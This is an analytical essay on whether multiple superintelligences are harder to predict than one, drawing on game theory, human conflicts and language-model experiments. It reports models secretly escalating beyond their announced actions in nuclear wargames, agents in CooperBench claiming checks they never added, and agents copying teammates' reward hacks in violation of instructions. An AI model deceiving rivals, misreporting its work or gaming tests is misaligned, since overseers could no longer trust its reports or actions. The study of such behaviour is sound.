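If Deep Blue plays an equally strong program, each steers the game towards its own victory, and they can't both succeed. A strange move is still probably a good one, but the reply may be equally strange and good. Similarly, the brain-altering AI wants a world where every brain is altered, and the choice-preserving AI wants one where none is. Together they could produce either of these worlds, a compromise or a war. Knowing their goals isn't enough to predict which, because the outcome also depends on how strong each AI is, what it believes about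 the other and what it has committed itself to. If one AI is much stronger than the other, its goal is again a good guide to the outcome.

### Many stable outcomes

An AI acting alone may have several best plans, but they are all equally good by its own standards, so an observer can predict how well it will do without knowing which plan it will choose. Two AIs can have several equilibria, and how well each AI does can depend on which one they reach.

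In the earlier example with medicine, each group got 2 units of happiness if both AIs helped their own users, and 3 if both helped the other's. If only one AI was generous, its own users got nothing and its rival's got 5. Suppose the AIs now face this choice every day, and each gives every day 95% of the weight of the day before. Here are three of the many equilibria:

- Both always help their own users, and each group gets 2 a day.
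- Both help the other's users until someone breaks the pattern, after which both help only their own. Each group gets 3 a day. Keeping to this forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60 to each AI, while breaking it is worth 5 on the first day and 38 afterwards, or 43.
- They do the same, except that on every fourth day the first AI keeps its medicine for its own users while the second still gives its medicine away. The first AI's users average 3.5 a day and the second's average 2.25. On the worst day for the second AI, going along with this is worth about 43.8 to it, and refusing is worth 40.

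The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that if the players are patient enough, almost any achievable set of average payoffs can result from an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee alone. In this example, the first AI's users could average anything between 2 and about 3.67 a day. Even someone who knew both goals exactly, and knew that both AIs were perfectly rational, could not narrow that range further.

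Learning from experience may not make the outcome much easier to predict. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes two agents in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown date, or until someone betrays it, and will then defect forever. Each therefore cooperates until it thinks the other is likely to defect soon. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever, depending on the credences they started with.

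The folk theorem shows which outcomes could last, but not how likely each one is. It also assumes that the players can see what the others have done. AIs that can talk would probably avoid the worst equilibria, and theory can sometimes suggest which equilibrium to expect. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) notes that agents that learn separately and make occasional random errors tend to settle on the equilibrium that is safest when others are unpredictable, even if another would be better for everyone. Suppose a shared project is worth 10 to each AI if both join and nothing to an AI that joins alone, while working separately is always worth 6. An AI that thinks the other is equally likely to join or stay out expects only 5 from joining. Such learners would probably end up working separately, which makes them predictable but leaves each with 4 less than if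 both had joined.

Having several equilibria also matters less when they are equally good for people. In the earlier example with two vaccines, nobody could predict which one the AIs would agree on, but either would end the plague.

### How much work a prediction takes

Even when there is a single best plan, finding it may take too much computation. Computer scientists measure how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of a problem, n, usually in the worst case. When n is 10, a method that needs n² steps takes 100, one that needs 2ⁿ takes 1,024, and one that needs 2 to the power of 2ⁿ takes about 10³⁰⁸, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

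*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013, first presented in 2000) compares planning for one agent with planning for several. The agents act in a world that changes partly by chance, and the question is whether any plan can be expected to earn a given total reward within a limited number of steps.

| Who has to plan | Complexity | What this means in the worst case |
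|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees everything | P-complete | The work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size |
| One agent that sees only part of the world | PSPACE-complete | Known methods take exponential time |
| Two agents with the same reward that see different things | NEXP-complete | Any method probably takes doubly exponential time |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of their size. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than this, though the time may grow much faster. NEXP contains problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it is as hard as any other problem in that class. NEXP-complete problems provably have no fast solution. Most experts believe the same of PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody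 has proved it.

The two agents in the bottom row want exactly the same thing, so their difficulty doesn't come from conflict. The proof uses a puzzle with a gigantic grid, a few types of tile, and rules about which types can be neighbours. Each agent sees one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it, without knowing which square the other has seen. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, if their tiles break the rules about neighbours, or if one of them names the wrong tile for the corner. They can be sure of never losing a point only if they have agreed beforehand on how to tile the entire grid. Finding out whether such a tiling exists can be extremely hard, because a short description can specify an enormous grid.

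A single agent that sees only part of the world can reduce everything it has observed to one set of credences and plan from those, but two agents that have seen different things have no shared set to plan from. Each needs a plan that covers everything it might see and works with whatever the other does after seeing something else. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of an agent that has two possible actions and makes one of two possible observations at each step. Ten steps allow about a million different histories, and the number of plans that say what to do after every history has more than 105,000 digits.

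Two benevolent AIs with separate information may be unable to work out the best result available to them, and so may an observer. The observer then could not predict their actions from the simplest forecast about capable agents with a shared goal, which is that they will achieve the best result. The AIs would have to use shortcuts, and the observer would need to know which ones.

These are worst cases, and real problems may be much easier. Garrido-Merchán says that two agents are no harder to plan for than one if a communication channel lets each of them see everything the other sees. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) found that communication made no difference to the worst case in any class of problem it studied. These findings are compatible because, in models like the paper's, sending a message can lower the agents' score, so the agents have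 to work out when a message is worth sending. The paper also identifies some shared-goal problems that agents can solve quickly. Two AIs running separate continents, connected only by a joint score, would have a much easier problem than two running one hospital together.

Planning can be hard for a single agent too. If the agent sees only part of the world and there is no limit on how far ahead it has to plan, no algorithm can solve every case.

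### Finding an equilibrium

AIs with different goals have no single best plan, so an observer would usually look for an equilibrium instead. In 1950 Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one, if the players can choose at random. Finding one is PPAD-complete, even for two players. Every PPAD problem has a solution, for a reason similar to this one. If you stand at a dead end in a finite building and your corridor never branches, it must have another end, but that end may be too far away to reach. Most experts believe that no shortcut works for all PPAD problems, but nobody has proved it.

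The difficulty would affect the AIs as well as the observer. The computer scientist Kamal Jain said of market equilibria, "If your laptop cannot find it, neither can the market." If an equilibrium is too hard to find, there is less reason to expect the AIs to reach it.

The contrast with a single agent remains when nothing is hidden. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) shows that in games where two players see everything and never move at the same time, it is PPAD-complete to find an equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the current state of the game. The corresponding problem for a single agent is in P.

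An observer might settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by switching strategies. For any two-player game with payoffs from 0 to 1, fast methods can find an approximate equilibrium in which neither player could gain more than about 0.31. For ten players, a simple method guarantees only that no player could gain more than 0.9, which is almost useless. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any limit below 1, there is some number of players for which no fast method can guarantee it. This result assumes that the hardest PPAD problems take close to exponential time, an assumption called PPAD-ETH.

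In 2026 preprints, OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude reported faster methods for a famous logic problem that would refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a better-known assumption than PPAD-ETH. Deng and colleagues explain that the improvement is too small to contradict PPAD-ETH directly. OpenAI also reported a proof of a conjecture called PCP-for-PPAD. Yakov Babichenko, Christos Papadimitriou and Aviad Rubinstein had already shown that if this conjecture is true, then in some large networks of players it is PPAD-hard even to find a situation in which all but a certain fraction of the players are nearly satisfied.

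A shared interest doesn't necessarily make an equilibrium easy to find. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026) proves hardness for networks where each pair of linked players gets the same payoff from their interaction, even if every player has only two options. These problems belong to CLS, a class inside PPAD that experts also believe to be hard.

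Two AIs choosing among three policies could find every equilibrium almost instantly. Finding one becomes hard when there are many players or a vast number of options. But a computer can quickly find a correlated equilibrium if it is given all the payoffs. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted source privately advises each player, and nobody gains by ignoring the advice. Two superintelligences that trusted the same source might therefore be much easier to predict, although they would first have to find such a source.

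### Predicting a predictor

To choose well, each AI has to predict the other, which is also trying to predict it. In William Goldman's novel *The Princess Bride*, Vizzini has to guess which of two cups his opponent has poisoned. He reasons at length about what his opponent would expect him to expect, then drinks from one cup and dies, because both are poisoned. He had given that possibility a probability of zero, so reasoning about his opponent's reasoning could never have saved him.

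AIXI, an idealised superintelligence defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, can learn to predict any world that a computer program could simulate, but it is not guaranteed to learn to predict a second AIXI. It considers every such world, gives simpler ones a higher starting probability, revises the probabilities as it learns, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer program can carry out these calculations, so a world that contains a second AIXI is generally not one of the worlds that the first considers. The second has the same problem predicting the first.

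The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game will come close to playing an equilibrium if each initially assigns some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. They called this probability a "grain of truth". The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that includes the best response of a player who assigns positive probability to every strategy in the set.

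Small sets of strategies that give each player a grain of truth are easy to find, but adding one more strategy can remove that property. The players in Leike and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma have a grain of truth because each one's best response has the same form as the strategies it expects from the other. If they also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, their best responses may no longer be in the set. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the world it is trying to predict, but two agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

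John Nachbar showed in 1997 that, in many repeated games, no set of strategies can include each player's best strategy and also let players learn to predict every strategy in the set. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they don't. Suppose neither player chooses at random, and the first can learn to predict every strategy in the set, including the second's best one. Once the first player has learned to predict that strategy, they will win every round, so the strategy can't be the second player's best.

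Players could avoid this by choosing at random, but Dean Foster and Peyton Young found an obstacle in 2001. A rational player is willing to choose at random only if it expects exactly the same payoff from both options. If the payoffs in matching pennies change by tiny unknown amounts, an exact tie almost never happens. The players therefore stop choosing at random, and they either fail to predict each other or don't respond rationally to their predictions.

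### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Leike and colleagues solved the problem in theory by giving every agent access to the same reflective oracle, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. An agent can query the oracle about whether the probability that a program outputs 1 is above a given value, even if that program also queries the oracle. If a program queries the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite, the oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random with equal chances, which makes the program equally likely to do either. Leike and colleagues show that the programs with access to this oracle include every ordinary program and the best responses of agents who consider all programs with access to it, so each agent has a grain of truth about the others.

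This is not enough if the agents don't know what game they are playing. In another of Leike and colleagues' examples, two agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds, although either could win every round by changing its strategy. Neither does, because each started out convinced that any change would probably lead to zero reward forever, and neither tests this belief.

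Agents that experiment can avoid this trap. Leike and colleagues prove that agents using a method called Thompson sampling come close to an equilibrium even in an unknown game. Each agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its credences, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. But the theorem only measures how well each agent does from its current situation. Agents could still satisfy it after their experiments included a war that killed everyone, as long as they did as well as they could from then on.

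The strategies in these proofs are only "limit-computable", meaning that a program can produce better and better approximations but can never determine when it is close enough to stop. So the result shows that superintelligences could have consistent beliefs about each other, but not how to calculate what they will do. It also doesn't establish which equilibrium they will approach, or when.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which the 2016 work had not properly done. It also explains why the earlier impossibility results don't apply. Nachbar's result requires that for every strategy that uses chance, the set of strategies contains one that doesn't use chance and makes only moves the first might have made. The paper's set doesn't meet this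 condition. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply because the oracle can make two options exactly equal in value, and because the agents' payoffs can't be changed by arbitrary real numbers.

Wyeth and colleagues admit that it is hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle. They suggest that the assumption might make sense for members of a common culture, which could include AIs that learned from the same human writing. Two AIs with very different designs might each have a consistent picture of the world that excludes the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a related method, the "reflective universal inductor", which also gives agents a grain of truth about each other.

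An AI might also try to be unpredictable. Hibbard argues that an AI in the real world is in danger if other agents can predict it, and proposes a design that could help it avoid this. A single superintelligence would have little need for such a defence, unless it wanted to hide something from people. Two rivals preparing for war would have a strong need for it, and whatever they did to confuse each other would confuse people too. If the AIs wanted to cooperate, they would have a reason to be predictable and might show each other what their programs will do. This would also help any observer who could read the programs to predict them.

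### Learning that never settles

AIs that can't calculate an equilibrium might still reach one by trial and error. But each would be adjusting to a rival that was also adjusting, so both might keep changing their strategies without reaching one.

Suppose two AIs with the same goal each have 100 units of food a day, and together they need to send 100 units to the north and 100 to the south. On the first day each sends 60 north, so the north gets 120. Each sees that this is 20 too many and sends 20 fewer the next day, so the north gets only 80. Each then sends 20 more, the north gets 120 again, and the cycle repeats forever. If each AI had corrected half the error, they would have solved the problem in a day, and a single AI in charge of all the food would have solved it at once.

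A cycle like this is easy to predict once someone has noticed it, but chaos is much harder to predict because tiny differences grow into large ones. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so an uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. Greater intelligence can't overcome this, because nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the size of an atom.

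Learning in games can be chaotic too. In 2002, Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and J. Doyne Farmer found chaos in a model of two players learning rock-paper-scissors. Tobias Galla and Farmer (2013) studied two-player games with many possible moves and randomly generated payoffs. The players gradually used moves more often if they had done well. Depending on the game and on how the players learned, they settled into a single stable pattern, settled into one of a huge number of stable patterns, or never settled. In the chaotic cases, their behaviour could be so complicated that it was effectively random. Total payoffs changed little for a while and then changed in sudden bursts, much as prices do in financial markets.

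Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) extended the analysis to more players. They calculated that, in games with many possible moves, the range of conditions under which learning settles into a stable pattern shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. They concluded that chaos and similar behaviour are the norm in complicated games with many players. This supports the claim that a thousand superintelligences would be harder to predict than two, but it is weaker evidence that two would be harder to predict than one.

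Benevolent AIs might be less prone to chaos than these models suggest. In Galla and Farmer's games, chaos was typical when one player's gain tended to be the other's loss. When the players' interests were mostly aligned, they tended to settle into one of many stable patterns. Two AIs that both value human happiness might therefore be hard to predict because they could settle into any of many equilibria. If each sees the other's paradise as a disaster, they might never settle. Superintelligences would also probably do much more than repeat what had worked; for example, they could notice that their strategies weren't settling and discuss it.

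It isn't clear that cleverer learning would be enough to reach an equilibrium. *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) examines whether players fail to reach one because of the shape of the games or because the computation is too difficult. It shows that, except in certain special games, there are always rules of adjustment that lead to an equilibrium. But it conjectures that if players could follow such a rule efficiently at every step, every problem in the complexity class PPAD would have a fast solution. The paper confirms this for three families of rules.

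### When groups are easier to predict

Adding agents sometimes makes their combined behaviour easier to predict. Engineers can forecast motorway traffic quite well without knowing which driver will brake next. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder had computer programs trade with each other by making random offers, barred only from trading at a loss. The programs achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade. The rules of the market produced this result, so an observer could have predicted it without knowing how the traders think.

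Garrido-Merchán describes a mathematical version of this idea called a mean-field game, in which each agent reacts to the average behaviour of all the others. For a group of n agents, the error in this approximation is at most about 1/√n of the range of payoffs, times a constant that depends on the problem. Ignoring the constant, this limit is 0.01 for 10,000 agents, 0.1 for 100, 0.32 for ten and 0.71 for two, where the approximation is almost useless. The method also assumes that no single agent matters much, but one superintelligence might be able to destroy all the others.

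A large population of superintelligences could therefore be predictable in some respects even if two were not. This doesn't contradict Sanders and colleagues' findings on chaos, because in their games every player had its own complicated set of interactions with all the others. In a mean-field game, each player responds only to the average behavior of the population. A thousand AIs trading electricity might be closer to a mean-field game, while a thousand AIs forming and breaking alliances would be closer to the chaotic games.

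Pure conflict between two players is also easier to analyse than most mixtures of conflict and cooperation. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a single value, the average payoff that each player can guarantee whatever the other does. In matching pennies, each player can guarantee winning half the time. A game may have several equilibria, but they all give the same payoffs, and a computer can quickly find one from a full table of payoffs. Even when two learners never settle on a strategy, their average payoffs can approach the game's value.

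Results about two-player zero-sum games are little help with a war between superintelligences, because wars destroy things that both sides want and so are not zero-sum. Zero-sum games with more than two players also may not have a single value, and finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for some three-player games. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves a similar result for games between two teams of two, even though teammates have identical interests.

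If two superintelligences merged, an observer would again have one agent with one goal, but would still need to know what weights the AIs had agreed on. These can decide whether the merged AI compromises or does everything one of them wanted. The merged AI would also be easier to predict only while it stayed single, and it might split. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that a single AI could split when it tests a new version of itself and the new version resists deletion. An AI spread across a galaxy might lose control of distant parts because messages take so long to reach them. Conflicting subgoals might also turn into separate agents that compete for resources.

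### Moves, winners and people

Whether several superintelligences are harder to predict depends on what an observer wants to know. This comparison assumes that the observer knows each AI's goal:

| What to predict | One superintelligence | Two of similar strength |
|---|---|---|
| Its next move | Very hard | Very hard, and an AI may be hiding its plans from its rival |
| Who gets their way | Almost certainly the AI | Uncertain, and possibly neither |
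| What happens to people | Roughly what its goal implies | Depends on the goals and on how the AIs interact |

A second superintelligence makes little difference to the top row, because people could not have predicted the first one's moves. It makes a large difference to the second row. What happens to people may be no harder to predict than before if both AIs would treat people similarly. If both would cure chronic pain and end poverty, an observer could predict those results without knowing which AI would prevail, unless the AIs obstructed or fought each other. But if one would alter every brain and the other none, the observer would have to predict how the AIs would deal with each other.

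The comparison changes if nobody knows the goals. Suppose a single superintelligence is equally likely to be the choice-preserving AI or the brain-altering one. An observer can't tell whether it will put everyone or nobody under the choice-preserving method. Now suppose both AIs exist and the choice-preserving one would win a war 60% of the time. With the figures from the earlier bargaining example, a deal would put between 50% and 70% of humanity under the choice-preserving method, so the observer could predict the share of people under each method more accurately than with one AI. If the AIs fight instead, the observer has to predict both the winner and how many people will survive.

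## What human groups and present AI systems show

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the available evidence comes from human groups that said they wanted the same thing and from experiments on language models.

Human groups have fought real wars in which they could lose everything, and their history can show whether a shared aim is enough to keep the peace. But people also care about their own survival and status, which a benevolent AI might not, and nobody can check what people really want. Language models are closer to the AIs in the argument, and researchers can repeat an experiment on them thousands of times while changing one detail. But they are much weaker than superintelligences, and nobody suffers if a simulated war goes badly. Either kind of evidence can refute a sweeping claim, such as that agents with a common aim never fight, but neither is enough to estimate how likely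 two superintelligences are to go to war.

### The Sino-Soviet split

In the early 1950s, the Soviet Union and China were allies that shared the declared aim of a communist world and revered the same texts by Marx and Lenin. In 1956, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced his predecessor, Joseph Stalin. He also said that communist and capitalist states could coexist peacefully, and that some countries might reach socialism without violent revolution. The Chinese leader, Mao Zedong, came to regard this as a betrayal of the cause. Mao was also less afraid of nuclear war than Khrushchev was. In Moscow in 1957, he said that if half of humanity died in one, the other half would remain and the whole world would become socialist. The two countries' dispute was partly about method, like a dispute between two AIs over a risky and irreversible plan.

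In 1959, the Soviet Union broke a promise to give China a sample atomic bomb, and in 1960 it recalled its technical experts from China. In 1963 and 1964, Chinese newspapers published nine long attacks on Soviet doctrine. Soldiers from the two countries fought over a river island in March 1969, and Soviet officials hinted that they might bomb China's nuclear sites. The two prime ministers met at Beijing airport that September, and the crisis eased. Relations did not return to normal until 1989.

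The two countries also competed to lead world communism. After Stalin's death, Mao saw himself as its senior figure. When the Soviet Union proposed a jointly run radio station and submarine fleet in 1958, he took it as an attempt to control China. Historians disagree about how much the doctrine mattered. Lorenz Lüthi gives ideology the most weight in *The Sino-Soviet Split* (2008), while Sergey Radchenko stresses the struggle for supremacy in *Two Suns in the Heavens* (2009).

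Two later events help to distinguish doctrine from rivalry as causes. China had accused the Soviet Union of being too soft on the United States, but in 1972 Mao welcomed President Nixon to Beijing and began to side with the Americans against the Soviets. Doctrine alone can't explain that change. Albania's leaders, however, seem to have meant at least some of what they said about doctrine. Their country was much too small to lead world communism and relied on Chinese aid, but they still quarrelled with China during the 1970s, partly over Nixon's visit, and lost the aid in 1978.

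The Sino-Soviet split shows that sharing a declared aim and a set of texts doesn't guarantee peace. It is weaker evidence about AIs that don't mind who makes people happy, because both governments wanted to lead and both put their own country's security first. It also stopped well short of full-scale war, as one might expect between two nuclear powers with so much to lose. Communist states did go to war elsewhere. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978, and China invaded Vietnam two months later.

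### Rebels who fight each other

Testing whether similar beliefs make groups more or less likely to fight requires more than one case. Civil wars provide many, because rebels against the same government often attack each other. In *Fratricide in rebel movements*, Gade, Hafez and Gabbay (2019) studied 30 armed groups in Syria from 2013 to 2015. They used the groups' statements and social media posts to identify 508 episodes of infighting, including gun battles, assassinations and the capture of rival fighters.

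Researchers scored each armed group in Syria's civil war from 1 to 5 on three questions: how far it saw the war as a struggle between Sunni and Shia Muslims, how strictly Islamic a state it wanted, and how much it wanted to change Syria's borders. Across clashes, the correlation between the two sides' average scores was −0.62, so groups mostly fought others with different beliefs. A positive correlation would have meant that they mostly fought groups like themselves.

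Some of this would have happened whatever the groups believed, because the Islamic State, at one end of the scale, took part in 41% of the episodes and could not fight itself. Gade and colleagues therefore ran 10,000 simulations in which each group had about as many fights as in reality but chose its opponents without regard to ideology. The average correlation in these simulations was −0.28, and none was as far from that average as the real figure. Ideological distance still made fighting more likely after they accounted for the groups' size, location and foreign sponsors, and for the Islamic State's unusual aggressiveness. Groups of unequal size also fought more, though this result was less consistent. Sharing a foreign sponsor made no clear difference.

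In a companion study of Syrian rebels, Gade (2019) and the same two co-authors also found that ideological similarity was a primary driver of military cooperation. Both results fit the idea that an AI has less reason to fight a rival when it sees some value in the rival's plans. But the Syrian groups disagreed about what kind of state should exist after the war, so the study is more relevant to AIs with different goals than to AIs that disagree only over method.

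Groups with similar ideologies have sometimes fought each other. The Islamic State split from the al-Nusra Front, al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, in 2013, and the two fought often. In *Fratricidal Rebels* (2020), Hafez argues that challengers from the same ideological family are especially threatening because they can break up a group from within and, if they succeed, leave it with no influence in the wider movement. He expects extremists to respond by killing their rivals, and more moderate groups to look for allies, try to outbid the challenger or change sides. His evidence is a single case, the Algerian civil war of 1992–2002. In *Modeling Inter-Rebel Group Conflict with Network Analysis*, Derpanopoulos (2018) studied 22 groups in Lebanon's civil war and also found fighting between groups from the same religious sect, although such groups can have very different politics.

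These findings are compatible because groups with distant beliefs have more to disagree about, while groups with similar beliefs compete for the same recruits and for leadership of the same cause. Two benevolent AIs would not need recruits and would have less reason to compete for leadership, unless they cared which of them made people happy.

Doctrine can also serve as an excuse. *Not My Brother's Keeper* (Hafez, 2019) examines how armed Islamist groups justify killing one another, for example by accusing a rival of straying from true belief or of being a fanatic who discredits the movement. Hafez thinks these justifications don't necessarily drive the struggle for power, but they make it easier to defend in public. Gade and colleagues answer a similar objection by pointing out that groups usually published their programmes soon after forming, before they had fought other rebels. An AI that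 attacked its rival and said it had done so for the good of humanity would be just as hard to interpret.

### Do AIs with the same instructions agree?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of AIs can fail. Miscoordination is when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict is when agents with different goals fail to. Collusion is when agents cooperate though people don't want them to, as when competing sellers agree to keep prices high. Two AIs that both aim at human happiness could miscoordinate if they mean the same thing by happiness, or come into conflict if they mean different things.

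AI companies write documents that set out the principles their models should follow, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested whether models make the same choices when such principles conflict. They started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew random pairs, and had AI models write requests that set the two values against each other. One request was for an exciting story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. Many of the requests strongly favored one of the two values.

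Zhang and colleagues gave more than 300,000 requests to twelve models (five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI and one each from Google and xAI). They scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. Anthropic's models tended to favour ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's favoured efficiency.

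The five OpenAI models are the more interesting test because the same published document covered them all. They still disagreed sharply on 26,295 requests after Zhang and colleagues removed near-duplicates. For example, when asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another the market. In a random sample of 1,000 of these requests, AI judges found all five answers acceptable for 18%, so the document left room for quite different choices. For another 5%, none of the five clearly passed.

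The judges disagreed with each other too. Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole Model Spec and assessed 5,000 answers. Any two judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time. In one case, a user had asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model had refused. Gemini judged that the refusal served the user's real interests, while Claude judged that the user had a right to adapt the family's own story. The Kantian AI and the invasive happiness AI could disagree in a similar way.

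This supports the premise that a shared description of a goal leaves room for dispute. It doesn't show how often models disagree in ordinary use, since the researchers deliberately looked for hard cases. Some of the differences may also come from ability, because two of the five OpenAI models were smaller "mini" versions. A superintelligence might be better at working out what the document's writers wanted, but if they had never decided how to weigh two principles, there would be no intention for it to discover. A model's answer to a request is also not a final goal, and none of the models tried to stop another from answering differently.

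### Teammates who get in each other's way

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can work together on software, using 652 tasks created from real open-source projects. In each task, two agents had to add different features to the same program. The features were compatible but usually required changes to the same parts of the code. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message the other. The researchers then combined the two sets of changes and tested both features.

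Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent that had to add both features. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

The agents succeeded about as often without messaging as with it. When they could send messages, they spent up to a fifth of their actions doing so, and they were less likely to edit the same lines in incompatible ways. In one case, the agents successfully divided up the lines of code but never discussed what values their code should use, so the combined program failed.

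Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures to find their causes. In 42%, an agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if the agent weren't doing it. In 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner couldn't check. For example, one agent said it had added a check to part of the program, but the check was missing from the combined code. The other 26% involved poor communication, such as ignoring a direct question.

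This is mostly miscoordination. Neither agent gained anything from the other's failure, and they could divide the work differently as long as both features ended up in the program. But they did not perfectly share a goal, because each agent saw only its own assignment and had to get that feature into the final version. The result fits the mathematical finding that planning is much harder for two agents that see different things than for one that sees everything.

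Better models could avoid most of these failures. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are much more capable. The successful pairs already used methods that a superintelligence would presumably find obvious, such as agreeing on exactly who would edit which lines. The rate of clashing edits was 29% when an agent stated a plan in its first message and 52% when it didn't. Two superintelligences could also give each other access to their work, which the experiment didn't allow. Unchecked promises could still be a problem if neither could see everything the other was doing.

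### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, reports 21 games in which language models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each played one game against a copy of itself. Every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew this had happened.

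At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The models behaved quite differently from one another:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Used tactical nuclear weapons** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| **Threatened all-out nuclear attack, or went further** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| **Won when there was no deadline** | 100% | 25% | 0% |
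| **Won when there was a deadline** | 33% | 38% | 75% |

Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 twice chose something slightly less extreme, which accidents then escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks led the other side to back down only 25% of the time.

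The models also misled each other. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but once the conflict was more serious, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that its opponents learned to ignore it. When it was about to lose at a deadline, it attacked, surprising opponents who remembered its restraint. An AI that had watched a rival behave peacefully for years could likewise fail to expect an attack.

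Payne's design made peace difficult. One side in each game was the aggressor, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. The descriptions of the leaders drew on the early Cold War, and one leader was a gambler who loved dramatic gestures. Any territory one side gained was lost by the other, and the side that acted more aggressively gained ground, so a model that made concessions was likely to lose. The models may have been playing the game as designed, and their choices could not kill anyone. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

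The games are weak evidence about whether benevolent AIs would start a war, because the models' task was to win a contest, not to protect anyone. In the matches between copies, much depended on the combination of model and situation. Two copies of Claude finished their game in seven turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals such as alerts. The copies in each match had the same training, but the game gave them opposing interests, as serving two rival governments would. The deadline results also suggest that peaceful behavior in earlier tests is not a reliable sign that an AI will stay peaceful in a crisis.

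### Cheating that spreads

An AI's behavior can also depend on what it sees other AIs do. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave language models programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions prohibited writing code specially designed to pass that test, which counted as cheating, and told agents to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task.

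Agents working in teams could read a file that showed their teammates' programs and, in most cases, whether the system had accepted them. In most experiments, Vaid put a cheating program in the file and varied what else the agents saw. These figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that he used most, and come from several experiments:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
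| Only honest programs | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of agents with none. Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

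Vaid gives two possible explanations. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, and they often mentioned it when they explained their choice. Or the file may show agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied cheats that the system had rejected. The second would matter less for a superintelligence, which would hardly need a teammate to show it how to cheat.

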